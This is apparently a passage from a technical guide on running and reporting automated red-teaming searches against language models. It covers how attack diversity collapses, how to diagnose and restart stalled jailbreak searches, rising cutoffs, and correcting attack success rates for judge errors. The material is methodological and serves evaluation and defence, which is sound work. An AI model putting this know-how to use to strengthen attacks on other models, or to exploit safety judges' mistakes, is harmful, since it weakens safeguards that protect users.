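| Spread within each behaviour, relative to the start | It falls over several rounds | Fell to between 0.52 and 0.71 in the second study |
| Spread of passing attacks, relative to all attacks | It is well below 1 | Between 0.70 and 0.93 in the second study |
| Largest family's share of passing attacks and of all attacks | Its share of passing attacks is higher | 18% against 7% early in the run where it later reached 74% |
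| Share of attacks with the most common opening | It keeps rising | Rose from 7–16% to 83–88% with a trained target |
| Success rate of the less common attacks | It stays high while their share falls | About half still succeeded late in the two full-rate arms |
| Average length | It rises, so the spread needs adjusting | Grew by 40% to 90% in the second study |

Small changes in ADR from one round to the next are mostly noise. With 208 attacks per sample, the first study's intervals were 0.15 to 0.19 wide on average, while ADR typically moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 between updates. A fall over three or four rounds is therefore better evidence of narrowing than a single low value.

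The family comparison may give the earliest warning. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, hypothetical framing was 2.7, 2.1 and 1.3 times as common among successes as among all attacks. Those runs ended with hypothetical framing at 74%, 62% and 41% of attacks, respectively. With only three runs, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, so the ratio is worth logging but not reliable enough to depend on.

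An evolutionary search should also record each attack's parent. If most of the current attacks descend from two or three ancestors, the search may be about to narrow even if its prompts still look different.

Someone should also read a random sample of passing attacks every few rounds, including some from the less common families. In AdvGRPO and in the work of Beutel and colleagues, reading the attacks revealed repeated tactics when the numerical measures suggested more variety. The reader should write down each attack's family before looking at the automatic labels, since those labels can make a new attack look familiar.

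## Finding out why a search has stopped improving

A search's success curve can go flat for at least four reasons:

- **Saturation.** Almost every attack passes the cutoff, so better attacks can't raise the success rate.
- **No signal.** Almost no attack passes, so the program has nothing to build on.
- **A selection limit.** The attacks no longer differ in ways that selection can use.
- **Resistance.** The target withstands everything this kind of search can produce.

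The right response depends on the cause. Raising the cutoff can restart a saturated search, for example, but it makes a lack of signal worse. Each cause has its own test, and the cheapest come first:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Rescore stored attacks at a higher cutoff | The success rate at the higher cutoff is still rising |
| No signal | Lower the search cutoff | Scores begin to rise |
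| Selection limit | Restart from unselected attacks, or combine separate runs | The new run passes the old level |
| Resistance | Try a different kind of search | Only the new kind of search gets further |

Before running any of them, a tester should break the success rate down by behaviour. A rate stuck at 60% could mean that attacks on every behaviour succeed 60% of the time, or that attacks on 60 of 100 behaviours always succeed and attacks on the other 40 never do. In the second case, the search is saturated on most behaviours and has no signal on the rest, and no single change to the cutoff will fix both problems.

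### When nearly everything passes

In the second study by Tava, ASR@8 for the attacker trained alongside its target was 92% after 8 updates, 96% after 12 and 100% after 24. On that curve the attacker had almost finished improving by update 8. But the share of its individual attacks that succeeded rose from 50% to 84% between updates 12 and 24. By the end, ASR@8 could not separate the three arms at all:

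| Arm, after 24 updates | ASR@8 | ASR@1 | Share of all attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained alongside | 100% | 96% | 84% |
| Fixed target | 100% | 77% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 100% | 50% | 53% |

If each attack has an independent 53% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds (ASR@8) is 99.8%. Raising the chance per attack to 84% can add only 0.2 percentage points to ASR@8. Even at a 30% chance per attack, ASR@8 would be about 94%.

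Tava's judge gave only a pass or a fail, so a higher cutoff wasn't possible, but counting single attacks served the same purpose. With a graded judge, a tester can recalculate the success rate of the stored attacks at a higher cutoff. Suppose the rate over the last three rounds was 96%, 97% and 97% at a cutoff of 0.5, but 22%, 35% and 47% at 0.9. The search is still improving, and the tester needs to change only the reported figure.

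If the rate at 0.9 is flat too, the next check is how many attacks pass the search cutoff. When nearly all of them do, the cutoff selects very little, and the program needs a higher one or a rule that keeps a fixed percentage of attacks. If most attacks already have the judge's maximum score, no cutoff can separate them. The judge would have to compare responses in pairs, as in *Rainbow Teaming*.

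Counting successful strategies can also distinguish attackers when success rates can't. *CoFiBreak* reports an ASR@10 of 98.8%, which a better attacker could barely improve on. Its attacker still found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method.

### When nearly nothing passes

Tava's first study included an alarm for missing signal. The program skipped an attacker update if fewer than 64 of the round's 1,536 attacks had nonzero weights. With groups of 16, this means that at most about three of the 96 groups contained both successes and failures. Six skipped updates in a row would have ended the run. A separate rule would have ended the run if ASR@8 had reached 50% and then stayed at or below 10% for four checkpoints, which would suggest that a working attacker had broken down. None of the three runs triggered either rule.

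A long run of failures is only weak evidence that a request cannot succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled answers to harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful if the judge scored it at least 0.75. For some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. If a request succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success.

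The stored scores show whether a lower search cutoff could help. If no attack passes a cutoff of 0.7 but the scores range from 0 to 0.4, a cutoff of 0.3 may give the attacker a usable set of parents. If every attack scores exactly 0, no cutoff will separate them, and the search needs a judge with finer-grained scores or different starting prompts. The reporting cutoff can stay at 0.7.

### Breeders' tests for a selection limit

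*The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse I* (Roberts, 1966) reviewed seven lines of mice that researchers had bred for large or small size until they stopped responding to selection, which took between 11 and 28 generations. It was hard to tell when a line had reached its limit because average weights kept moving up and down. One large line lost 16 g in five generations while selection for large size continued.

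A flat stretch can also end by itself. In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse II* (Roberts, 1966), a line of large mice suddenly got heavier after 20 generations at an apparent limit. Roberts thought the most likely explanation was a rare new combination of genes.

Breeders can *reverse the selection* to find out whether useful variation remains. They breed from the smallest animals in a line that has stopped getting larger. If later generations are smaller, the animals still differ genetically in size, so something other than a lack of variation stopped the line from getting larger. Roberts's large line did not respond to reversed selection, so its useful variation had effectively run out. A line of small mice, however, readily became larger when he reversed the selection. Roberts concluded that the smallest mice had been less likely to survive long enough for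 the breeder to choose them, so natural selection was cancelling the breeder's choices.

Conditions can also limit improvement. *Selection limits*, a textbook page from Groen Kennisnet, describes quail whose body weight stopped increasing after about 25 generations of selection, then rose again when the birds got better feed.

A red team can run the same test by building on its lowest-scoring attacks for a few rounds. A second branch, built from randomly chosen attacks, is needed for comparison because rewriting may weaken attacks no matter which ones the program picks. If the low-scoring branch falls clearly below the random one, the attacks still differ in ways that their rewrites inherit, so something other than a lack of variation is holding the scores down, perhaps a filter on the prompts, the top of the judge's scale, or the target. If the two branches score about the same, the population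 has probably run out of useful variation.

An easier check is to use the search log to measure the slope of offspring scores against parent scores over the last few rounds. In Roberts's large line, offspring weight no longer depended on the father's weight. A slope near zero can also come from noisy scores, so the tester should rescore some parents before relying on the slope.

### Restarting and combining runs

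Roberts then tried to push the large mice past their limit of 32 g. Roberts crossed four large lines that had each reached a limit (*The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse III*, 1967), and then crossed one of them with unselected mice. In a separate experiment, Roberts irradiated males to cause mutations (both in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse IV*, 1967).

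| Source of new variation | Weight eventually reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Other selected lines | 40 g | No clear gain for 6 generations |
| Unselected mice | About 36 g | 9 generations to get back to 32 g |
| Irradiation | About 33 g | No gain for 9 generations |

The mice's gain after irradiation was too small to distinguish from the effect of a change in conditions. In a red-teaming search, the equivalent steps are pooling attacks from separate runs, bringing back stored first-round attacks, and making the attacker's rewrites more random. More random rewrites may work better for attacks than irradiation did for mice, because a language model can make much larger changes than a mutation does.

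Combining lines doesn't always help. Roberts crossed three lines of small mice, and after 24 generations of selection their descendants still weighed more than two of the original lines had. A red team that pools attacks from several runs should therefore also keep each run's attacks separately.

The delays matter when deciding how long to run a restarted search. Roberts thought that useful genes from one line were often close on a chromosome to less useful ones, so selection couldn't separate them at first. He also started a second line from the same cross, using mice whose ancestors had mated at random for seven generations, and it responded to selection immediately. The mechanism is different for prompts, but an attacker may also need several rounds to combine the good parts of two attacks. A tester who stops a pooled run after five rounds could miss its gain. A reasonable minimum is to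 run it for as long as the original search took to level off.

The lines had made half of their gain quickly. Under Robertson's theory, this suggests that selection had fixed nearly all the useful gene versions and chance had eliminated few. Roberts at first accepted this inference, but these crosses showed that each large line lacked useful versions that others had. A fast early rise is therefore poor evidence that a search has found everything it could.

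### When only a different search helps

If separate runs and the pooled run all stop at the same level, the attacker may be unable to write anything better, no matter how the program selects attacks. Researchers can test this by switching to a stronger attacker model, attacks over several turns instead of one, or another search method. They should keep the target, judge and reporting cutoff the same so that the scores remain comparable.

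If the new search succeeds, the tester can give some of its attacks to the old search as starting prompts. If the old search improves them, it only lacked a starting point. If it makes them worse, the problem is probably how it rewrites attacks.

If several different searches fail, the target may be resistant, but only to those kinds of search at that number of attempts. After 3,000 independent attempts without a success, the success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Attacks rewritten from one another are not independent, so they justify less confidence.

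### Raising the cutoff in stages

A search can avoid a lack of signal by starting with an easy cutoff and raising it. Engineers use this idea to estimate the probability of rare failures, such as the collapse of a building in an earthquake. They call it *subset simulation*, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces it to an older technique called *multilevel splitting*. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the procedure. With 1,000 samples per stage, it works like this:

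1. Draw 1,000 independent samples from the ordinary range of inputs and score them.
2. Sort the scores and set the first cutoff halfway between the 100th and 101st highest, so that 10% pass.
3. Start a chain from each of the 100 passing samples by changing it slightly at random. If the changed version still passes, it becomes the next sample in the chain. Otherwise the chain repeats the current one. Ten samples per chain give 1,000 samples above the first cutoff.
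4. Set the next cutoff so that 10% of the new samples pass, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the samples pass the final cutoff. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed at each stage.

Subset simulation can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the product of four stages, each with a probability of 0.1. With N direct samples of an event of probability p, the relative error is √((1 − p)/(Np)), so a 10% error requires about a million samples. In subset simulation with N independent samples per stage, the squared relative error of one stage is 0.9/(0.1·N), or 9/N, and four stages add up to 36/N. Setting this equal to 0.1² gives 3,600 samples per stage, or 14,400 in total, far fewer than direct sampling needs.

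The samples in a chain are not independent, because each is a small change to the one before it. Ten near-copies of a passing sample provide little more information than the sample itself. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) accounts for this by multiplying the squared error by 1 + γ, where γ is about 3 for well-tuned chains. That raises the total to about 57,600. If errors also carry over fully from one stage to the next, the same formula gives about 230,000, which is still less than a quarter of what direct sampling requires.

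The size of each change affects γ. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, explain that small changes produce near-copies, while large ones often fail the cutoff, so the chain repeats its current sample. An attacker's rewrites involve the same tradeoff.

Zuev and colleagues also found that keeping anywhere from 10% to 30% at each stage is about equally efficient. The formula for independent samples shows why, if it allows fractional numbers of stages:

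| Share kept at each stage | Stages | Total samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 39,600 |
| 10% | 4 | 14,400 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 13,100 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 13,700 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 17,700 |

Keeping 1% needs only two stages, but so few samples pass that each stage is expensive to estimate.

The product of these shares is a real probability only because the chains keep the samples representative of ordinary inputs. A red-teaming attacker doesn't try to do this, so multiplying its pass rates does not show how often the target fails in normal use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how common the failure is.

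*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a language model's internal activations instead of its text. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method beat the strongest alternative on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. Those models are tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on current ones.

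### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, also raises its cutoff in stages, but it carries a probability distribution from one round to the next instead of a set of samples. In each round, the program draws candidates from the distribution and sets the cutoff at a chosen quantile of their scores, often the top 10%. It then refits the distribution to the candidates that passed.

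Suppose the goal is a score of 90. If the top tenth of the first round starts at 62, the cutoff is 62. After refitting, the top tenth might start at 75, raising the cutoff to 75. Once the top tenth starts above 90, the cutoff stays at 90, because the goal is to reach 90, not to maximise the score.

Repeatedly training an attacker model on the best tenth of its own attacks follows the same rule. It provides a signal whenever the scores differ, but it can quickly reduce the variety of attacks. Suppose two attack families start with equal shares, and one family's attacks are selected twice as often as the other's. The ratio doubles each round, and after five rounds the stronger family has 97% of the attacks.

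### A rising cutoff for each cell

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, give every cell of an archive its own gradually rising cutoff. Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, accepts a candidate with score f if f is above the cell's cutoff t, and then updates the cutoff:

t ← (1 − α)t + αf

The search moves towards candidates with the largest improvement, f − t. Suppose a cell's cutoff starts at 0 and the search finds five solutions in a row there, each scoring 100. With α at 1, the improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the search leaves the cell after one good result. With α at 0.5, they are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays long enough to refine what it found. With α at 0, the improvement is always 100, so the search tends to stay in the cell.

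Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested five values of α on several numerical problems and a simulated robot arm. The table gives the average share of archive cells filled in 20 trials:

| α | Smooth objective | Objective with a flat top | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 19% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 83% | 79% |
| 1 | 44% | 34% | 76% |

Any gradual rise did far better than either extreme on the first two problems, and the exact rate mattered little. On the robot arm, where no method could fill more than about 80%, even the extremes did fairly well.

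The flat-topped objective resembles a saturated search. When every solution has the same score, an archive that keeps only improvements gets no further signal from a cell it has already filled. Under CMA-MAE, each visit raises the cell's cutoff a little. A new attack exceeds the cutoff by 0.90 in a cell visited once before and by 0.35 in a cell visited ten times, if all attacks score 1.0, cutoffs start at 0 and α is 0.1. The search therefore moves towards kinds of attack it has tried less often, without a separate bonus for novelty.

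The cutoff lags behind the best score in the cell, so a new candidate can replace a better one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore store the best solution from each cell separately. The right α also depends on the number of cells, since each cell gets more visits when there are fewer of them. Their conversion formula raises an α of 0.01 to about 0.039 when every cell is split into four.

According to *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025), which extends the method to several objectives, exploration is quick at first when the cutoffs rise too fast, but the reward for new cells soon runs out and coverage stops growing. The search also explored poorly at the lowest α tested, 0.02. None of these experiments involved text, so a red team that uses the rule would have to tune α on its own search.

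### When a rising cutoff strands the search

Raising the cutoff in stages works only if partly successful attacks lead to fully successful ones. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) states the equivalent assumption for subset simulation: the region above each intermediate cutoff gradually takes the shape of the final failure region. When it doesn't, the chains can get trapped in one area and miss other kinds of failure, according to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026).

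Suppose a red team wants attacks that score 90. Attacks in family F start at about 60 and improve steadily, but never get beyond 85. Attacks in family G start at about 30, but a single change to their approach would take them to 95. If the search keeps the best tenth of attacks, the first cutoff might be 65, which eliminates G. The cutoff then climbs and levels off at about 84.

A selection limit or a resistant target could produce a log like this one, but the cutoff caused the problem in this search. A cutoff will stall a search this way when all attacks compete in one pool, the leading family can't reach the final level, and rewrites rarely change an attack's family. The judge's scale can make this more likely. On the Strands Evals scale, for instance, attacks that score 0.3 for partial engagement may belong to different families from those that score 0.7.

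More samples help less than one might expect. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) notes that enough samples and runs will always give a good estimate for a given problem, but that one can always construct a harder problem that needs more.

A cutoff based on the best score so far can also stall a search by rising too high. In *ToxSearch*, one lucky answer that scored 1.0 would permanently raise the cutoff to 0.70, even if no other attack could reach it. The search would then depend on the prompts it takes from below the cutoff. The same problem arises when the target trains during the search, because the record score may come from an earlier, weaker version of the target. Scoring a new record several times before raising the cutoff prevents a lucky score from setting it. If the target is training, using only the current round's scores keeps the cutoff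 from reflecting an earlier version.

To test for stranding, a tester can take stored attacks from the families that disappeared, put them in a separate pool with a low cutoff, and see whether they pass the level where the search stalled. Running several independent searches reduces the risk of stranding, because they may not all get stuck in the same family.

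## Allowing for judge errors and comparing results across cutoffs

A strict cutoff keeps only the highest scores, which are the most likely to be inflated by a lucky answer or a judging error, so they usually fall when someone scores the same attacks again. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

### Why the best attacks score lower the second time

Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a *reliability* of 0.6. This means 60% of the variance comes from lasting differences between attacks, and the other 40% changes from one scoring to the next. When a tester scores the selected attacks again, they keep 60% of their lead over the mean, by the same reasoning as in the breeder's equation.

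| Share kept | Average when selected | Expected average when rescored | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.0 | 54.8 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 60.5 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 76.7 | 66.0 | 10.7 |

The top 1% are still better than the top 10%, so strict selection works, but it also exaggerates the scores more.

Averaging several scores per attack reduces the exaggeration. If the judge scored five fresh answers to every attack, the top 1% would average 72.0 at first and 69.4 on rescoring. But that takes five times as many queries. With a budget of 1,000 answers, a team could score 1,000 attacks once or 200 attacks five times. If it keeps the best 10 either way, those 10 should average 66.0 on rescoring in the first case and 65.0 in the second. So it is usually better to score many attacks once and then rescore only the best.

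Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 separate items. The final version's score on the small set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. With 16 items, the winner's real lead over the average of its group was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

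Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. More cautious rules for accepting changes did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found a consistent upward bias when researchers tuned a system and then reported the winning version's score from that tuning.

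Archives have the same problem in every cell. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that a candidate with a lucky score keeps its place until another scores higher, so an archive can end up with mostly lucky candidates. For reporting, they evaluate each stored candidate again, 512 times in their robotics experiments, and build a "corrected archive" from the results. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected version an "illusory archive", because some candidates have lucky scores and some belong in a different cell. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports the loss between the two versions, and a red team could also publish this loss for its own archive.

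Rescoring with the same judge exposes only errors that vary from one scoring to the next. If the judge always scores a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, attacks that produce that kind of answer will pass every time.

### When most recorded successes are false

Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them truly succeed. A judge with a *sensitivity* of 90% recognises 90 of the 100 real successes. If its *specificity* is 95%, it rejects 95% of the 9,900 failures but marks the other 495 as successes. Only 90 of the 585 attempts it marks as successes, or about 15%, are real successes.

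Suppose a stricter cutoff lowers the judge's sensitivity to 70% and raises its specificity to 99%. The judge now passes 70 real successes and 99 failures, so 41% of the attempts it passes are real successes. But it misses 30 real successes instead of 10. The table also includes a case where 30% of attempts succeed.

| True success rate | Cutoff | Reported ASR | Positives that are real | Real successes missed |
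|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lenient | 5.9% | 15% | 10% |
| 1% | Strict | 1.7% | 41% | 30% |
| 30% | Lenient | 30.5% | 89% | 10% |
| 30% | Strict | 21.7% | 97% | 30% |

The strict cutoff gives a more accurate attack success rate (ASR) when successes are rare, and the lenient one does when they are common, because its false positives happen to balance the successes it misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true ASR at which the two kinds of error cancel. It is (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), where q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, which works out to 33% for the lenient cutoff here and 3% for the strict one. The reported ASR is too high when the true ASR is below that value and too low when it is above.

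Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If the target refuses a request eight times and the judge wrongly marks 5% of refusals as successes, ASR@8 has a 34% chance of recording a success. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 8% after eight attempts and 63% after 100. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. A search that makes thousands of attempts can therefore find the judge's mistakes even if nobody trains it to exploit them.

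### Measurements of judge reliability

Published measurements of judges range from over 90% accuracy to little better than chance, partly because researchers tested them on different kinds of answers.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled sets of answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

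The second set contained no outright refusals, and 73 of its 330 answers were real successes. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been correct 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge labeled 55 real successes and 30 failures as successes, so about a third of its positives were wrong. Even with JADES's error rates, only about 19% of positives would be real if the true success rate were 1%.

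*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter judge, used by the safety organisation FAR.AI to test commercial models. To count as a success, an answer has to score at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful content it contains. On 600 answers that the team labelled by hand, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real successes, including a third of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If half of the attacks in each area succeeded, the judge would correctly identify successes on about 33% of attempts in biology and 44% in cybersecurity.

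*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favourable results. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper prints this percentage beside the wrong group, but its counts are clear.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced sample of these answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. Adjusting the cutoff didn't help. On a measure of how well a judge ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on one target, depending on the attack.

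These results probably understate how well the four judges would do on all of a search's output, since the sample left out the obvious refusals that StrongREJECT had already rejected. But the answers that pass a first judge are the ones that go into a red team's report, so the 22% is a serious concern.

Judge errors also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, had the highest attack success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its positives that were real. They recommend collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of positives are real and the errors are independent, collecting five raises the chance of at least one real success from 22% to 71%.

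Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers agreed with their judge on 91% of 80 answers they had chosen to be difficult. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges. Llama Guard counted many harmless answers as successful attacks, while a GPT judge had far fewer false positives but agreed less often with people, especially on two of the five targets. A team that validates a judge on one target therefore can't assume that the result holds for another.

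Disagreement between judges matters most near the cutoff. *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, had three leading models score 112 answers from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Each pair of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, but most disagreements were between a 1 and a 2. All three judges gave at least a 4 to each of the four answers counted as successes, though four are too few to establish that judges generally agree at that level. A team can check its own results by counting how many answers would change from pass to fail under another judge.

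### How Stable-GFlowNet handles noisy scores

A search can also allow for judge errors during training. Kwon and colleagues compared Stable-GFlowNet with the ordinary GFlowNet attacker. Both had an attack success rate of about 93%, but Stable-GFlowNet found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the ordinary attacker.

Stable-GFlowNet trains the attacker on pairs of attacks, correcting it when it doesn't write them in proportion to their rewards. Using pairs avoids the ordinary method's unstable estimate of the total reward but combines the noise from two scores.

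To limit the noise, the program ignores a pair if the logarithms of the two rewards differ by a set value, σ, or less. With σ at 0.1, it would ignore rewards of 0.80 and 0.84, whose logarithms differ by 0.05, but learn from 0.40 and 0.80, whose logarithms differ by 0.69. Because the rule depends on the ratio between the rewards, the program would also learn from 0.02 and 0.03, although that difference could easily be noise.

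The other main change is a filter for gibberish, which the judge sometimes scores at 0.2 to 0.3. The filter uses a reference language model to find the least likely pieces of text in each prompt, then averages their log-probabilities. If the average is below a cutoff, the reward is zero. Looking only at the least likely pieces keeps the filter from penalising a prompt just for being long.

Kwon and colleagues tested these parts separately:

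| Version | Distinct attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet with gibberish filter | 67 | 85.8% |
| Pairwise training with gibberish filter | 108 | 82.9% |
| The same, ignoring small differences | 121 | 92.2% |

When the usual penalty for unnatural wording replaced the filter, the ordinary method found 14 attacks and the pairwise method found 20. Most of the added variety therefore came from combining the filter with pairwise training. Ignoring small differences added only 13 attacks but raised the ASR by 9 percentage points.

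In the main comparison, the same classifier trained the attacker and counted its successes, so any overoptimisation against that classifier would have raised the measured attack success rate. The target model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the improvement may differ in size on current commercial models.

### When changing the cutoff reverses a ranking

Suppose a team runs the same number of attacks against two targets, and each target's scores follow a bell curve. Target X has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, while target Y has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8.

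| Cutoff | ASR against X | ASR against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 50% |
| 57 | 20% | 19% |
| 70 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Y looks less safe at a cutoff of 50, but X looks about ten times worse at 70. Y has the larger problem if answers that score 50 already cause harm, while X does if serious harm begins at 70. A team should decide which level matters before it sees the ranking, so that it can't choose the cutoff that favours its own model.

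X's scores may also vary more because the judge scores X's answers less consistently. If the attacks' true scores had a standard deviation of only 8 and the rest of the spread were noise, about one attack in 11,000 would have a true score above 70, so nearly all the successes recorded at that cutoff would be luck. Rescoring X's best attacks would distinguish the two explanations, because real successes would stay near their original scores while lucky ones would fall back towards 40.

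### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

A published comparison of two attack methods fails the first condition. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and selected the one most likely to count as a success, while GCG used only one answer. A request that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

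Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. At least one attempt succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attack's apparent strength may have come from repetition. A team that reports ASR@k should therefore include the result of simply repeating the original request k times.

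If one target's ASR uses a cutoff of 0.3 and another's uses 0.7, the difference between them is weak evidence of which target is safer.

A measurement can be invalid because the test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in the earlier study, one clearly violated the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

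Judge errors can also make equally safe targets look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

ASR = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, half the attacks truly succeed against each of two targets and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first target, and 90% and 70% on the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

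Solving the formula for α gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend:

α = (ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, correcting the reported rate of 5.85% using a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% gives the true rate of 1%. If the team had measured the specificity as 96%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 94%, it would be slightly negative, and the team would report it as zero. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-labelled failures, so checking the positives directly is often more practical when successes are rare.

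Correcting two targets' success rates with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them worse. Suppose 10% of attacks truly succeed against each target. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for the first and 85% for the second. The reported success rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%. Using the first target's error rates to correct both gives 10% and 20.6%, so the false gap grows from 9 to 10.6 percentage points.

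*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that dividing by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, amplifies this kind of error. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In a comparison on these questions, using a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them. If *J* is close to zero, the judge can barely separate right answers from wrong ones, and the team needs a better judge.

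### What a pass/fail label discards

Two targets can have the same attack success rate (ASR) and fail in very different ways. Suppose each faces 100 attacks, scored on the Strands Evals scale:

| Score | Target P | Target Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 0.7, P and Q both have an ASR of 20%. At 0.3, P stays at 20% while Q rises to 90%, and at 1.0, P is still at 20% while Q falls to 0%. P usually refuses but fully complies on 20% of attempts, while Q partly complies on 90% of attempts but never fully. A developer would need to fix different problems in each.

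Pass/fail labels also hide changes during a conversation. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues note that a target gets the same label whether it refuses firmly in every round or moves between refusal and partial compliance. In their conversations without a success, scores varied in the first three rounds and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten, so the targets seemed to become firmer under repeated pressure. The study had only one conversation for each pair of target and goal, so this pattern needs a larger test.

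Reducing scores to pass or fail also makes small differences harder to detect. If two targets' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and slightly different means, comparing pass rates takes p(1 − p)/φ(z)² times as many attempts as comparing average scores with the same precision, where p is the share of attacks that pass and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. That is 1.6 times as many if half the attacks pass, 2.9 times if 10% pass and 14 times if 1% pass. But an average can hide rare, severe failures, so it should be reported alongside the pass rates.

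### A procedure for reporting results

A red team can reduce most of these problems with six steps:

1. Save every attack, answer and score, including failures, along with the exact versions of the target and judge.
2. Collect at least five fresh answers to each winning attack and score them with a judge that the search did not use, as Zhao and colleagues did with a second classifier. Report the new scores alongside the originals.
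3. Have people label a random sample of passing and failing answers for each target and attack family. Passing answers alone can't show how many successes the judge missed.
4. Publish the share of attacks that reach each possible cutoff, with intervals, and mark the cutoff chosen in advance.
5. State each search cutoff separately from the reporting cutoff, and include the number of attempts per request.
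6. Give the number of attempts, the success rate and the share of successes confirmed on review for each attack family.

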